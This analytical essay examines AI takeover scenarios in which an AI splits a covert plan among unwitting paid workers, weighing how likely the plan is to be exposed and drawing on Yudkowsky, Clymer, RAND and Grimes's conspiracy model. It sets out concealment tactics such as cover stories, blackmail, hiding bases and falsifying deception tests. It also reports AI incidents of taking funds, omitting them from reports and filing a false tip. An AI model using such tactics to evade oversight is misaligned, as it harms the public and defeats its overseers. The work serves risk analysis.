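# Dividing an AI takeover plan among unwitting people: the assembly step and the risk of exposure

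## What a divided plan is and how it can be found out

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently take control of human affairs from people against their will. Anyone who describes a takeover has to explain how software without a body would get physical work done. One common answer is that it would pay people to do the work in pieces. A *divided plan* is one that its maker splits into tasks for different people, none of whom learns its purpose.

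Suppose an AI system is trying to set up a room of computers where it can run without its developer's knowledge. It has some money and an email address. It pays one person to rent a small office, another to sign for deliveries there, and a third to bring more equipment from a warehouse. A fourth, a technician hired through an advertisement, unpacks the equipment and connects it by following written instructions. All four are doing ordinary paid work and could describe it truthfully if asked. None of them knows that the client is an AI or what the room is for.

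Each of these jobs is a *fragment*, which is one task of the divided plan as the person doing it sees it. The driver sees only eleven boxes and an address. A person who does a fragment without knowing what it is for is an *unwitting participant*. In the *assembly step*, the *assembler*, which can be a person or a machine, physically combines the fragments into something that works. In this example, the technician does this in an afternoon in the rented office.

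People already run errands for software. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) cannot see or touch anything, and Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes how they turn to people for tasks that involve the physical world. RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people, suggests jobs such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reported that the site had more than 11,000 job ads and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. However, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site probably a gimmick, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a law paper on agents that hire people, notes that some users consider it a scam. Still,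 an agent can post a job there and a stranger can take it, and the example requires little more than that.

### Compartmentalization and the people involved

*Compartmentalization* is the practice of telling each participant only what the task requires. The idea is old (the Byzantines guarded the secret of Greek fire this way) and the reasoning is simple: people cannot give away what they do not know. The usual modern example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers learned only what their jobs demanded, while the leading scientists generally knew that the goal was a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was the only person who knew all of it. Krook puts a crime-planning AI in the position of the mastermind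 in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character with the whole plan in view. (In the films, Krook adds, the original plan almost always fails.)

Manhattan Project employees all signed a pledge of silence, so they knew there was a secret, but the technician in the rented office has made no such promise and doesn't suspect anything. This helps the planner because the technician won't go looking for a secret, but it also creates a risk, because the technician has no reason to avoid telling other people about an odd job.

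A plan can also use *knowing accomplices*, who understand its purpose, or enough of it, and help anyway. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, lists ways AI systems might recruit them, including blackmail and promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. An accomplice can handle surprises that the instructions didn't cover. But an accomplice can also betray the whole plan, while an unwitting participant (an "innocent agent" in criminal law) can give away only a fragment.

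A person who suspects something but does not ask falls between the two. Krook describes hired workers with a "don't ask questions" approach, and points out that a court might treat this as wilful ignorance and hold them responsible. Such a person is useful to the planner but also a risk, because they are already suspicious and only their preference for not knowing keeps them from asking.

People also move from one of these positions to another. The driver may think nothing of the first delivery but start to wonder by the sixth. If he then puts the thought aside, he is no longer an unwitting participant, though an observer would see no difference.

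### The two objections

Critics of the divided plan make two objections, which are easy to run together.

The *assembly objection* is that whoever puts the pieces of a divided plan together can see its purpose. Division hides that purpose by keeping the pieces apart, but they do nothing until someone assembles them, and the assembler sees them all. The risk of exposure is greater when the assembler is skilled. For example, a technician who knows enough to repair a fault in the room could also wonder why a company without staff needs so many machines.

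I think an assembler's chance of discovering the plan depends on how easily he can infer an object's purpose from the object itself. If it has only one plausible use, he will probably guess it. But he may understand every part of the job and learn nothing about the plan if the object has dozens of innocent uses. A technician who has built a room of computers, for example, knows what he has built but cannot tell from the room who will use it.

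The strength of the assembly objection also depends on how much thinking the assembly step demands. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he believed the scientists could not solve the hard problems without talking to each other. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes this openness as an exception to Groves's rules. This example supports the objection wherever people must work out for themselves how the parts fit, but much less where the planner has already done so and the assembler only follows directions. In the best-known scenario of this kind, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), the assembler follows directions to mix vials received by post.

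The *exposure objection* is that a plan is more likely to be found out the more people it involves and the longer it takes, because any participant can talk or blunder, even if none of them ever understands the plan. A *leak* is any passing of information about the plan to someone not meant to have it. *Exposure* is a leak, report or discovery that lets someone able to stop the plan recognise it. If the driver tells his wife about the boxes, that is a leak, and it will probably go no further. It may become exposure if she investigates fraud for a living and sees a pattern.

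The *exposure rate* is the chance of exposure per participant per unit of time. At an invented rate of 1 per cent per person per month, if four people work for six months (24 person-months), the chance that at least one of them exposes the plan is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent. If twenty people work for a year, the chance is about 91 per cent. The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others' and constant from month to month, and neither assumption is obviously true.

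The planner can also expose the plan through its own mistakes. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor makes a similar calculation for AI agents in general. If they carry out a million tasks a day, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will occur about 100 times a day. An AI that runs a divided plan has to write the advertisements, answer the questions and pay the invoices, and someone can see it make a mistake in any of these tasks.

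Answering one objection does not answer the other. If a robot replaces the technician, there is no human assembler to work out the plan, but the driver and the landlord still know what they saw. If a plan needs only two people for one afternoon, the exposure objection is weak, but one of the two may still understand the whole plan.

### From a clue to a stopped plan

Clues come from curiosity, error and reports. The driver is curious about the company, looks it up on his phone and finds that it has no website. A courier mistakenly leaves one of the boxes with the dentist next door, whose receptionist opens it. A tenant upstairs, who has no part in the plan and doesn't know it exists, complains to the landlord about fans that hum all night.

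These clues help stop the plan only if someone notices that something is wrong and reports it. The report must also reach a body that can act, such as the police or the AI's developer, and that body must act in time.

Even a developer running its own model can take months to notice that the model has misbehaved. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a training task used funds from a cryptocurrency account without the owner's permission and left the source of the funds out of its final report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that OpenAI discovered this on September 25, three months later. The funds were test currency with no monetary value, so perhaps nobody had much reason to look.

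People who do notice something may keep it to themselves. The driver who finds no website for his client has learned only that the firm is new or careless, as many clients are. To report it, he would have to think it serious, know whom to tell, and accept that he may lose the work. People who prefer not to ask questions are also unlikely to report what they notice.

A report can also fail to reach investigators. During a routine test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police tip form about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide with an invented sighting of a suspect. According to PhillyVoice, the tip was flagged as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic found the episode in late September while reviewing its test records and told the police on October 8. Blocking this tip was helpful because it was false, but an honest tip about a rented office and humming fans might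 look no more credible to a spam filter or a tired desk officer.

People who notice signs of a plan must also act in time. Karnofsky expects that a takeover attempt would give some warning signs but doubts that these would enable people to stop it. The Cold Takes essay compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people go from not fighting to fighting fairly quickly once they see an opportunity. Karnofsky also argues that property used by AIs would officially belong to humans, so authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. The essay assumes a huge population of AIs acting together rather than one AI with four errands, but the point about ownership also applies to the smaller case. An inspector who visits the office will find a valid lease and a technician with an honest story, and it is not clear what grounds she would have for switching anything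 off.

A plan is exposed when somebody able to stop it recognises it. The chain continues after exposure, because that person may still not stop the plan. Some discoveries also skip links in the chain, as when a developer finds the plan in its own records without an informant.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on how strong the links are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it held. A single clue then stops the plan about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and ten separate clues stop it almost certainly. If each link has only a 20 per cent chance, a single clue stops the plan about 0.16 per cent of the time, and ten clues stop it about 1.6 per cent of the time. Two people who agree on how many clues a plan would give off can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it would succeed.

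### What evidence could bear on the objections

Nobody has a record of attempted AI takeovers from which to count how often participants gave them away, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from probability models, the history of secret human projects, experiments, and smaller incidents involving AI systems.

Models can show what follows from a given exposure rate, but the rate has to be estimated separately. Historical cases can provide an estimate, but they are a biased sample because they exclude schemes that nobody ever found. They also took place under different conditions. The Manhattan Project had FBI background checks, censored mail and gates guarded around the clock. A hidden planner couldn't openly use any of these measures and would have to rely on participants finding the work too dull to discuss.

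Experiments can measure how often people notice a suspicious task and how often they refuse or report it, though study participants may behave differently from people who need the income. Researchers also test AI systems for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) object that such tests demonstrate behaviour that may not occur in real-world settings, and argue for collecting evidence from actual use. The OECD's incident monitor describes one such attempt in its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). According to the entry, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems that ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived users.

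Eastern Eye (2026) reported that by August the think tank's observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers, and believes that it undercounts incidents. An incident enters the database only after someone has noticed it, thought it significant and reported it in public, so the database only lists cases in which the first two links of the chain held. It can't be used to estimate how often those links fail, which is what we would most like to know about a divided plan.

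The more serious incidents of summer 2026 have a different limitation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines several cases in which advanced models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real computer systems without authorisation. It places these cases at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control and lists deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources among the behaviours involved. The cases are reason to take the planner in the example seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about the driver and the technician, because breaking into a computer system does not require a stranger's physical help.

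## Scenario arguments about who puts the pieces together

Yudkowsky's vial scenario, from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is a divided plan with very few parts. In it, an AI becomes far better than people at biochemistry and emails orders for biological material to one or more commercial laboratories, which send it out by courier. The AI also finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them as instructed. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds a better one, and so on, until the AI can make things without human hands. Yudkowsky guesses that this could take about a week from when the AI understands proteins well enough.

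Nobody in the story has to keep a secret. The laboratory staff fill an order like any other, the courier carries a small parcel, and the person who mixes the vials believes a cover story or prefers not to ask. The plan stays hidden partly because it involves few people and is over within days. At an invented exposure rate of 1 per cent per person per month, ten people would expose it within a week about 2 per cent of the time. It also stays hidden because someone who doesn't understand the plan can do the last step.

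The plan depends on the design working the first time someone mixes the ingredients. If it fails, the AI needs another delivery, more time and someone who can explain what went wrong. That person will probably know more than the one who mixed the first batch.

The chapter presents the vials as one possible route, not a forecast. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in that week, and Yudkowsky supposes that it might find something better. The chapter compares the AI's task to breaking into a computer by combining several small weaknesses, where an intruder who finds one route closed tries another. Showing that the vials would not work therefore does not refute the chapter. But another route could need more people, more time or a better-informed assembler, in which case its secrecy would need a new argument.

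### Accomplices, dupes and machines

The scenario treats paid, blackmailed and fooled people as interchangeable, but as assemblers they would pose very different risks of exposure. A blackmail victim may not know what the vials are for, but he knows that someone is forcing him to mix them, so he has a reason to go to the police and something to tell them. A paid assembler might know a great deal or nothing.

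A knowing accomplice could correct mistakes or report the plan. Trying to recruit him is dangerous even if he refuses, because the AI has to tell him something before it learns his answer, and each refusal leaves a person who knows about the plan and wants no part in it.

Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, gets round this by putting the recruitment late. In this story by an AI safety researcher, an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers and prepares a biological weapon. It picks out criminal groups and cult leaders in advance and vaccinates them or posts them protective suits, but it asks them to join only when the weapon is already killing people and the economy is collapsing. The recruits work under cameras and microphones, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears by the next morning. By then U3 has much less need for secrecy, because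 there is hardly anyone left to report to. (A gang leader who got a protective suit from a stranger before an epidemic might well have mentioned it to somebody.)

Until the attack, U3 relies on people who don't know about its plan. It sets up biotechnology companies with real employees and boards, and few people would guess that the articulate chief executive on a video call is an AI. The laboratory workers get their orders through earbuds and wear headsets that film what they see. They think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One morning they find a test animal dead and covered in mould. The experiment has succeeded, but they conclude that something has gone horribly wrong.

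These workers do notice something, but they fail to understand it because the cover story already explains it as the harm that experimental treatments often do to animals. The cover story is well chosen, but it probably works better on some people than on others. A trained microbiologist on the staff might ask why a dementia treatment should grow mould, and might not accept the answer that came through the earbuds.

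The headsets address a weakness in the vial scenario. If the fooled person mixes the vials and nothing happens, he can't tell whether a vial spoiled on the way, he misread a step or the design was wrong, so the AI learns only that the attempt failed. If he wears a head camera, the AI can look for the fault itself and use him only for the physical work. But some faults won't show on camera, and he may have to run tests that reveal more to him about what he is making.

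Using a machine to put the pieces together would avoid the risk that a human assembler becomes suspicious, but the AI would have to get the machine from somewhere. If it buys one, there is a seller, an invoice and someone who signs for the delivery. If it takes over someone else's machine, the owner may notice, for example, that a warehouse robot is running at night. Building one requires a workshop and someone or something to work in it, which raises the same problem of who does the assembly.

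These earlier witnesses see much less than a human assembler would, because a firm buying laboratory robots for the plan looks like any other buyer. On this point, using a machine does answer the assembly objection, and doing so may become easier. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns in a paper on robotics and advanced AI that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving as bodies for hostile AI systems. Automated equipment can already do some laboratory work. The developers of one prototype reported that it turned emailed designs into drugs and vaccines within a day or two, without human intervention.

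General-purpose robots are further off, even in scenarios with very fast progress. In Clymer's story, people still outnumber robots by a million to one in August 2026, and U3 has people do its delicate laboratory work. Robots do not outnumber human labourers until 2031, long after U3 has won.

### New technology and the first attempt

Many critics of the vial scenario think that the mixture would not work. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) would need experiments, though it might learn from much less data than people do. To build a new kind of nanobot, a machine on the scale of molecules, it would need good laboratories that could run precisely specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

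The post considers the objection that engineers sometimes get a complicated machine right the first time. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works at once, but only because other people have already studied every chip on it and made the chips' behaviour predictable. New molecular machines have no such stock of parts. According to the post, simulation does not solve this problem, because physicists know the relevant laws but cannot in practice use them to calculate how a large system will behave, so they still have to measure many things.

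Someone who designs unusual arrangements of atoms for a living makes a similar complaint in *For FAI*, an online discussion about whether nanotechnology is a good example for explaining the dangers of AI. This specialist doubts that a lack of intelligence is the only thing stopping people from making nanomachines out of a few bottles of chemicals. They compare the task to building Lego models by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

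The most important objection for a divided plan is that the AI could run its experiments in secret or disguise them as something harmless. The post answers that most of what the AI needs to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't learn this from unrelated experiments. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the experiments would give the plan away, because experiments on molecular machines can still look respectable. A company that says it is developing medicines has a good reason to make and test strange molecules, and Clymer gives U3 this cover.

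The first reply to the post, which appears to be Yudkowsky's, says that people reasoned the same way in 2008 about protein folding, the process by which a protein takes its shape. Some thought that not even a superintelligence could predict it. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of certain proteins chosen for being predictable. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, and it is nowhere near a superintelligence.

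This is a strong reply to anyone who says that a scientific problem is too hard for any mind. It is a weaker reply to the argument that experiments are necessary, because AlphaFold 2 learned from a database of proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out. Someone would still have to make any measurements that are missing. Other participants in the discussion point out that AlphaFold 2 has low confidence in parts of its own predictions, and that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to predict how it will behave among other proteins. Small errors also add up in a design that has to work without being tested.

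Defenders of the scenario have better arguments than the one based on AlphaFold 2. One is that people depend on experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes, so a mind that made far fewer could go much further between tests. Another is that an AI could design molecules the way engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by allowing a margin for what it didn't know. It could also try many designs at once and let most of them fail.

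A third suggestion, which matters more for secrecy, is that the AI might build the experimentation into the design, so that the mixture corrects its own faults and nobody has to send results back. The person with the vials would then only need to mix them once, without measuring anything. The commenter who suggests this gives no example, saying that any example would understate what is possible. The commenter also would not take an even-odds bet on either side of whether a superintelligence could make nanobots without experiments.

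The disagreement depends on how many rounds of experiment it would take to turn the idea into something that works, and neither side gives a number. If human researchers would need ten thousand rounds and a superintelligence only twenty, the AI would still need twenty sets of measurements and someone able to take them. By the end, that person might have a fairly good idea of what they were making, even if they didn't know who it was for.

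Some rounds would also be slow however fast the AI thinks, because cells take time to grow and parcels take time to arrive. Other sceptics argue that an AI can't speed up a production line just by sending it new software, because faster production usually needs different machines, which people have to build and install.

Clymer's scenario falls between the two positions. U3 needs several laboratories with human staff. Many of the experiments take days, and these delays are its biggest bottleneck. Although U3 does as much as it can in simulation, using billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment, it still needs three months to make the first essential component of its weapon and another month to make the second. This is extremely fast for biology, but it gives the workers months rather than days to wonder about their employer.

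It also requires computing power that an escaped AI might not have. One commenter on the nanobot post argues that an AI loose on the internet would need huge computers to design nanobots, but would need nanobots to build those computers. U3 avoids this problem because it has secretly taken over its developer's data centres, which assumes that the developer has missed something enormous.

The nanobot post claims only that the need for human laboratories could delay an AI by years, provided that the people in charge want the delay and get some cooperation from the rest of the world. The argument would be weaker if factories could make new machines without much refitting, or if robots could run a whole laboratory. The post also accepts that an AI could take control of people without nanobots, by using them against each other. Such an AI would still depend on some of those people, so it would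 have to keep deceiving them or find another way to keep them working.

### How long a plan would have to stay hidden

In the study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers asked whether an AI could kill every human being, which is much harder than taking control. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

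The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, although the AI would also have to reach communities that shut themselves off. The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the plastic people produce in a year, would make the planet uninhabitable. But the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

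The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection, and keep running without human maintainers. On disease, the report says that an AI "would require the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics", so either a person or a machine would have to put the pieces together.

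The climate scenario is almost the reverse of the vial scenario. It has no assembly step, because the gases do their damage by collecting in the atmosphere, so the assembly objection does not apply. But the exposure objection applies fully, since chemical works would have to produce enormous quantities of the gases, and the AI would have to evade international monitoring and hide its intentions, its actions and their effects.

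A slow plan gives people more time to notice it, but they also need to know what to look for. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments and developers also lack a common framework for analysing the risk. An inspector at one chemical works could have years to find something and still think it was a local breach of the rules.

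Critics of the extinction study object that it uses the wrong test, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way would no longer need to hide, could take its time over anything else it wanted to do, and could order people to make weapons under some pretext.

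This is a good objection to a study of extinction, but the AI would still need secrecy at an earlier stage. Germany already had an army in 1940, and the Dutch knew about it. An AI without an army would have to acquire one, or a substitute, before anybody had a reason to surrender. The same critics suggest that the AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it needed. This would again divide the plan among people, so both objections to a divided plan still apply.

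An AI might also gain control without any secret physical project. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes what he calls agenda control, in which an AI shapes the options people see but leaves the decisions to them. He expects this to be "practically invisible", because people would never learn about the options the AI left out. But this route only works where people already let AI systems prepare their decisions, so it is not much use to a system that has just escaped from its developer.

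### Warnings and blocked routes

In Clymer's story, a whistleblower at the company that built U3 tells the press that the company has made an uncontrollable AI, but some readers take the article for a conspiracy theory. Rival AI systems, including some that are loyal to their makers, warn that the company's lie detectors for AI do not work. Officials dismiss these warnings because companies that have fallen behind have a strong incentive to slow the leader down. The company's researchers test whether U3 is deceiving them, but U3 controls the results.

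People notice that something is wrong and report it, but those who could act don't believe them. The whistleblower also knows nothing about the laboratories, and the laboratory workers have no reason to connect a dead animal with a newspaper story about a software company. Someone who had both pieces of information might have found it easier to take either one seriously.

Some of the story's other secrets look harder to keep. Before the attack, U3 builds bases on every major continent, fills them with excavators, manufacturing machines and military equipment, and hides them from satellites under large canopies. The canopies would not hide the bases from the drivers who delivered the excavators, or stop a neighbour from wondering what was underneath. Analysts start searching satellite images for the bases only after the epidemic has begun.

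The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a takeover story about an AI called Sable. In the book's online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers whether more time would help people resist. Governments could require laboratories to check the genetic material they make, for example, and companies could make the internet more secure. The supplement argues that even a massive effort of this kind probably wouldn't help much. If people closed one route, a superintelligence could start a cult, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. Most likely, it would find a route nobody can foresee today. The supplement concludes that the only realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

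Other critics of Yudkowsky argue that the world will have adapted by the time an AI can build working nanobots, because earlier inventions will have changed what people can defend themselves against. The supplement's answer would be that a superintelligence can do harm through any channel it can use to do good, so closing the obvious channels does not solve the problem.

The supplement is probably right that a planner of this kind would have alternatives, but they might not be equally easy to hide. A cult needs followers, and some followers leave and talk. A secret laboratory full of robots needs a building, electricity and spare parts, which brings in suppliers and takes time. If the vials were the planner's best option, closing that route would push it towards plans that involve more people or take longer, which would help anyone trying to catch it. How much it would help depends on how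 good the second-best option is, and the supplement's strongest claim is that people can't know what that option would be.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario is most useful when readers change one assumption and see what else has to change. If the vials need twenty attempts, the work takes months instead of a week and the person mixing them has to be able to take measurements, even if the AI is as clever as before. If the developer in Clymer's scenario discovers the intrusion into its data centres, U3 loses most of the computing power that lets it replace experiments with simulations, so it needs more laboratory work. If capable robots become common, neither scenario needs a human assembler, although both still need suppliers. These changes show that whether the design works on the first attempt and whether the developer notices the intrusion matter far more than whether the AI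 pays its helper or blackmails him.

These scenarios don't establish how likely any step is. A detailed story is often easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail is another thing that has to go right. Nor does a broken step in one scenario show that every other route fails. Scientific American reports that Vermeer's team was sceptical of numerical forecasts of extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent, and instead set out to examine how an AI could cause it. Clymer calls the two-year story a "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction, and warns that its guesses are probably wildly off. Clymer adds that they come from a 22-year-old who had not studied biology seriously since high school.

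The present abilities of AI systems are a separate matter that people can test. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. But tests of AI systems could not settle whether the staff of U3's laboratories would keep working for four months without one of them telling the wrong person about the mould, because that depends on the staff.

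## Models of exposure as people and time increase

Whether the staff of U3's laboratories would give the plan away depends partly on how many of them there are. The simplest model generalises the earlier calculation for four people over six months. It leaves out time and gives every participant the same independent chance, p, of exposing the plan before it succeeds. The chance that none of n participants exposes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them does is

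P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person's chance of exposing the plan (p) is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them does (P) is about 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. The first few people add almost a percentage point each, and later ones add less because somebody else is more likely to have exposed the plan already. Plans with 100 people have one exposure on average, but some will have two or three and 37 per cent will have none.

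To add time, let h be the exposure rate, here per person per year. On any one day, the chance that someone in a group of n exposes the plan is about hn/365, so the chance of getting through t years is about (1 − hn/365) multiplied by itself 365t times. With shorter and shorter intervals in place of days, this approaches exp(−hnt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. So

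P = 1 − exp(−hnt)

If 50 people each have an exposure rate of 2 per cent a year, the group averages one exposure a year. The probability of at least one exposure is 39 per cent after six months and 86 per cent after two years.

People and time enter this formula only as a product, the number of person-years. Fifty people working for six months therefore carry the same risk as 25 working for a year or 300 working for a month, but only if h stays constant.

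### Grimes's model

The best-known attempt to put real numbers into such a formula concerns conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could have stayed secret, given the number of people who would have had to keep quiet. The formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Here L is the chance of exposure within t years, N is the number of conspirators and p is the chance that a given conspirator exposes the conspiracy in a year. The part in square brackets is the basic formula applied to a single year. Grimes assumes that the conspirators generally want to keep the secret and that a leak from any one of them is enough to expose it. The model does not include the chance that outsiders discover the secret on their own.

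To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had brought to light. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was the use of unsound forensic tests at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed after years of writing to his superiors. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each scandal came out, which gives a lower limit for p:

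p > 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, appears because 1 − exp(−0.693) is one half.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes chose high counts because spreading one exposure over more people lowers the estimated chance that each of them will expose the secret. He then used the lowest of the three results, about 4 in a million, to favour the conspirators.

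For a moon-landing hoax, Grimes set N at 411,000, the number of people NASA employed at its peak in 1965, and the chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent after 3.68 years. A climate change hoax that included the main scientific bodies would reach the same level after 3.70 years, and one limited to about 29,000 published climate scientists would take almost 27. Grimes also calculated that, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years, 251 for fifty years or 125 for a century, which is roughly 12,500 person-years in each case.

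The paper's abstract claims that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but under Grimes's formula a conspiracy of 1,000 would take about 734 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. The claim makes sense only under the stricter standard of a 5 per cent chance, which the conspiracy would reach in about twelve and a half years.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies a later version of the model to the pandemic. This version measures time in weeks and lets the number of conspirators grow as more researchers publish on the disease. A hoax confined to about 53,000 employees of public health bodies would have an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks. If the researchers also had to know about the hoax, the time would fall to 50 weeks.

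### The correction and the readers' objections

The 2016 paper also covers groups that shrink as members die or are removed. In one example with 5,000 conspirators, the chance of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then began to fall. A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible. The curve is supposed to give the chance that exposure has already happened, and that chance cannot fall because an exposed secret stays exposed.

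The mistake was to apply the group's final size to the whole period. Suppose 100 people work on a plan for a year, ten remain for a second year, and each has an exposure rate of 1 per cent a year. The chance of exposure is 63 per cent by the end of the first year. The faulty method uses ten members for both years and gives 18 per cent by the end of the second. Using the actual group size in each year gives 67 per cent.

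Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the point within weeks and replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk moment by moment:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] ds)

N(s) is the number of conspirators at time s. The corrected curves never fall. The moon landing result does not change, because it assumed a constant number of people. For one-off events, the number of participants at which the chance of exposure rises above 5 per cent was originally given as around 650, with no time limit. The correction replaced this with 1,328 participants within ten years, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

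For a divided plan, N should include everyone who has ever taken part, so it can hardly shrink. The driver who stops making deliveries still remembers the boxes, and he may talk more freely once he no longer needs the work. In the example above, if the 90 people who left are as likely to talk as before, the chance of exposure after two years is 86 per cent.

Other readers mainly questioned the numbers used in the formula. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that one of the three estimates of p was more than fifty times as large as the others, and that nobody could get a general value from so few cases. Richard Tol also thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that there had been no estimates before, so three were an improvement, and that Grimes had used the lowest. Bauch added that correcting the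 formula for shrinking groups could only raise the chance of exposure, so the original was conservative.

Bauch is right that the correction doesn't change the main results, but Robbins's objection matters more to anyone who wants to use the model. By Grimes's formula, a secret shared by 1,000 people for ten years has a 4 per cent chance of exposure at the lowest estimate of p and an 89 per cent chance at the highest, so the answer depends on which scandal is used to estimate p. Using the lowest estimate is reasonable when arguing that a conspiracy of 400,000 people would have been exposed, because a higher one would only strengthen the argument, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether 1,000 people would be found out.

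The lowest of the three estimates may also be too high, because all three are based on secrets that were exposed. Grimes concedes that this could bias the result, but expects his other cautious choices to outweigh it.

### Counting the people who know

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects on different grounds that Grimes counts everyone in an institution instead of only the conspirators. If the moon landing had been a hoax, most of NASA's 411,000 workers could have believed in it as sincerely as the public did. Hagen sees no obvious reason why more than a few hundred people would have been able to reveal the hoax, so Grimes's count could be a thousand times too high. With N at 300 and p unchanged, the chance of exposure takes more than 2,400 years to reach 95 per cent.

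The same correction should also apply to the scandals from which Grimes estimated p. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew enough about PRISM to expose it, the estimate of p rises a hundredfold, to about 409 in a million. A moon landing hoax with 300 conspirators would then take about 26 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, which is much longer than 3.68 years but still within a human lifetime. Overcounting in the scandals and overcounting at NASA partly cancel out, so correcting only one gives implausible results.

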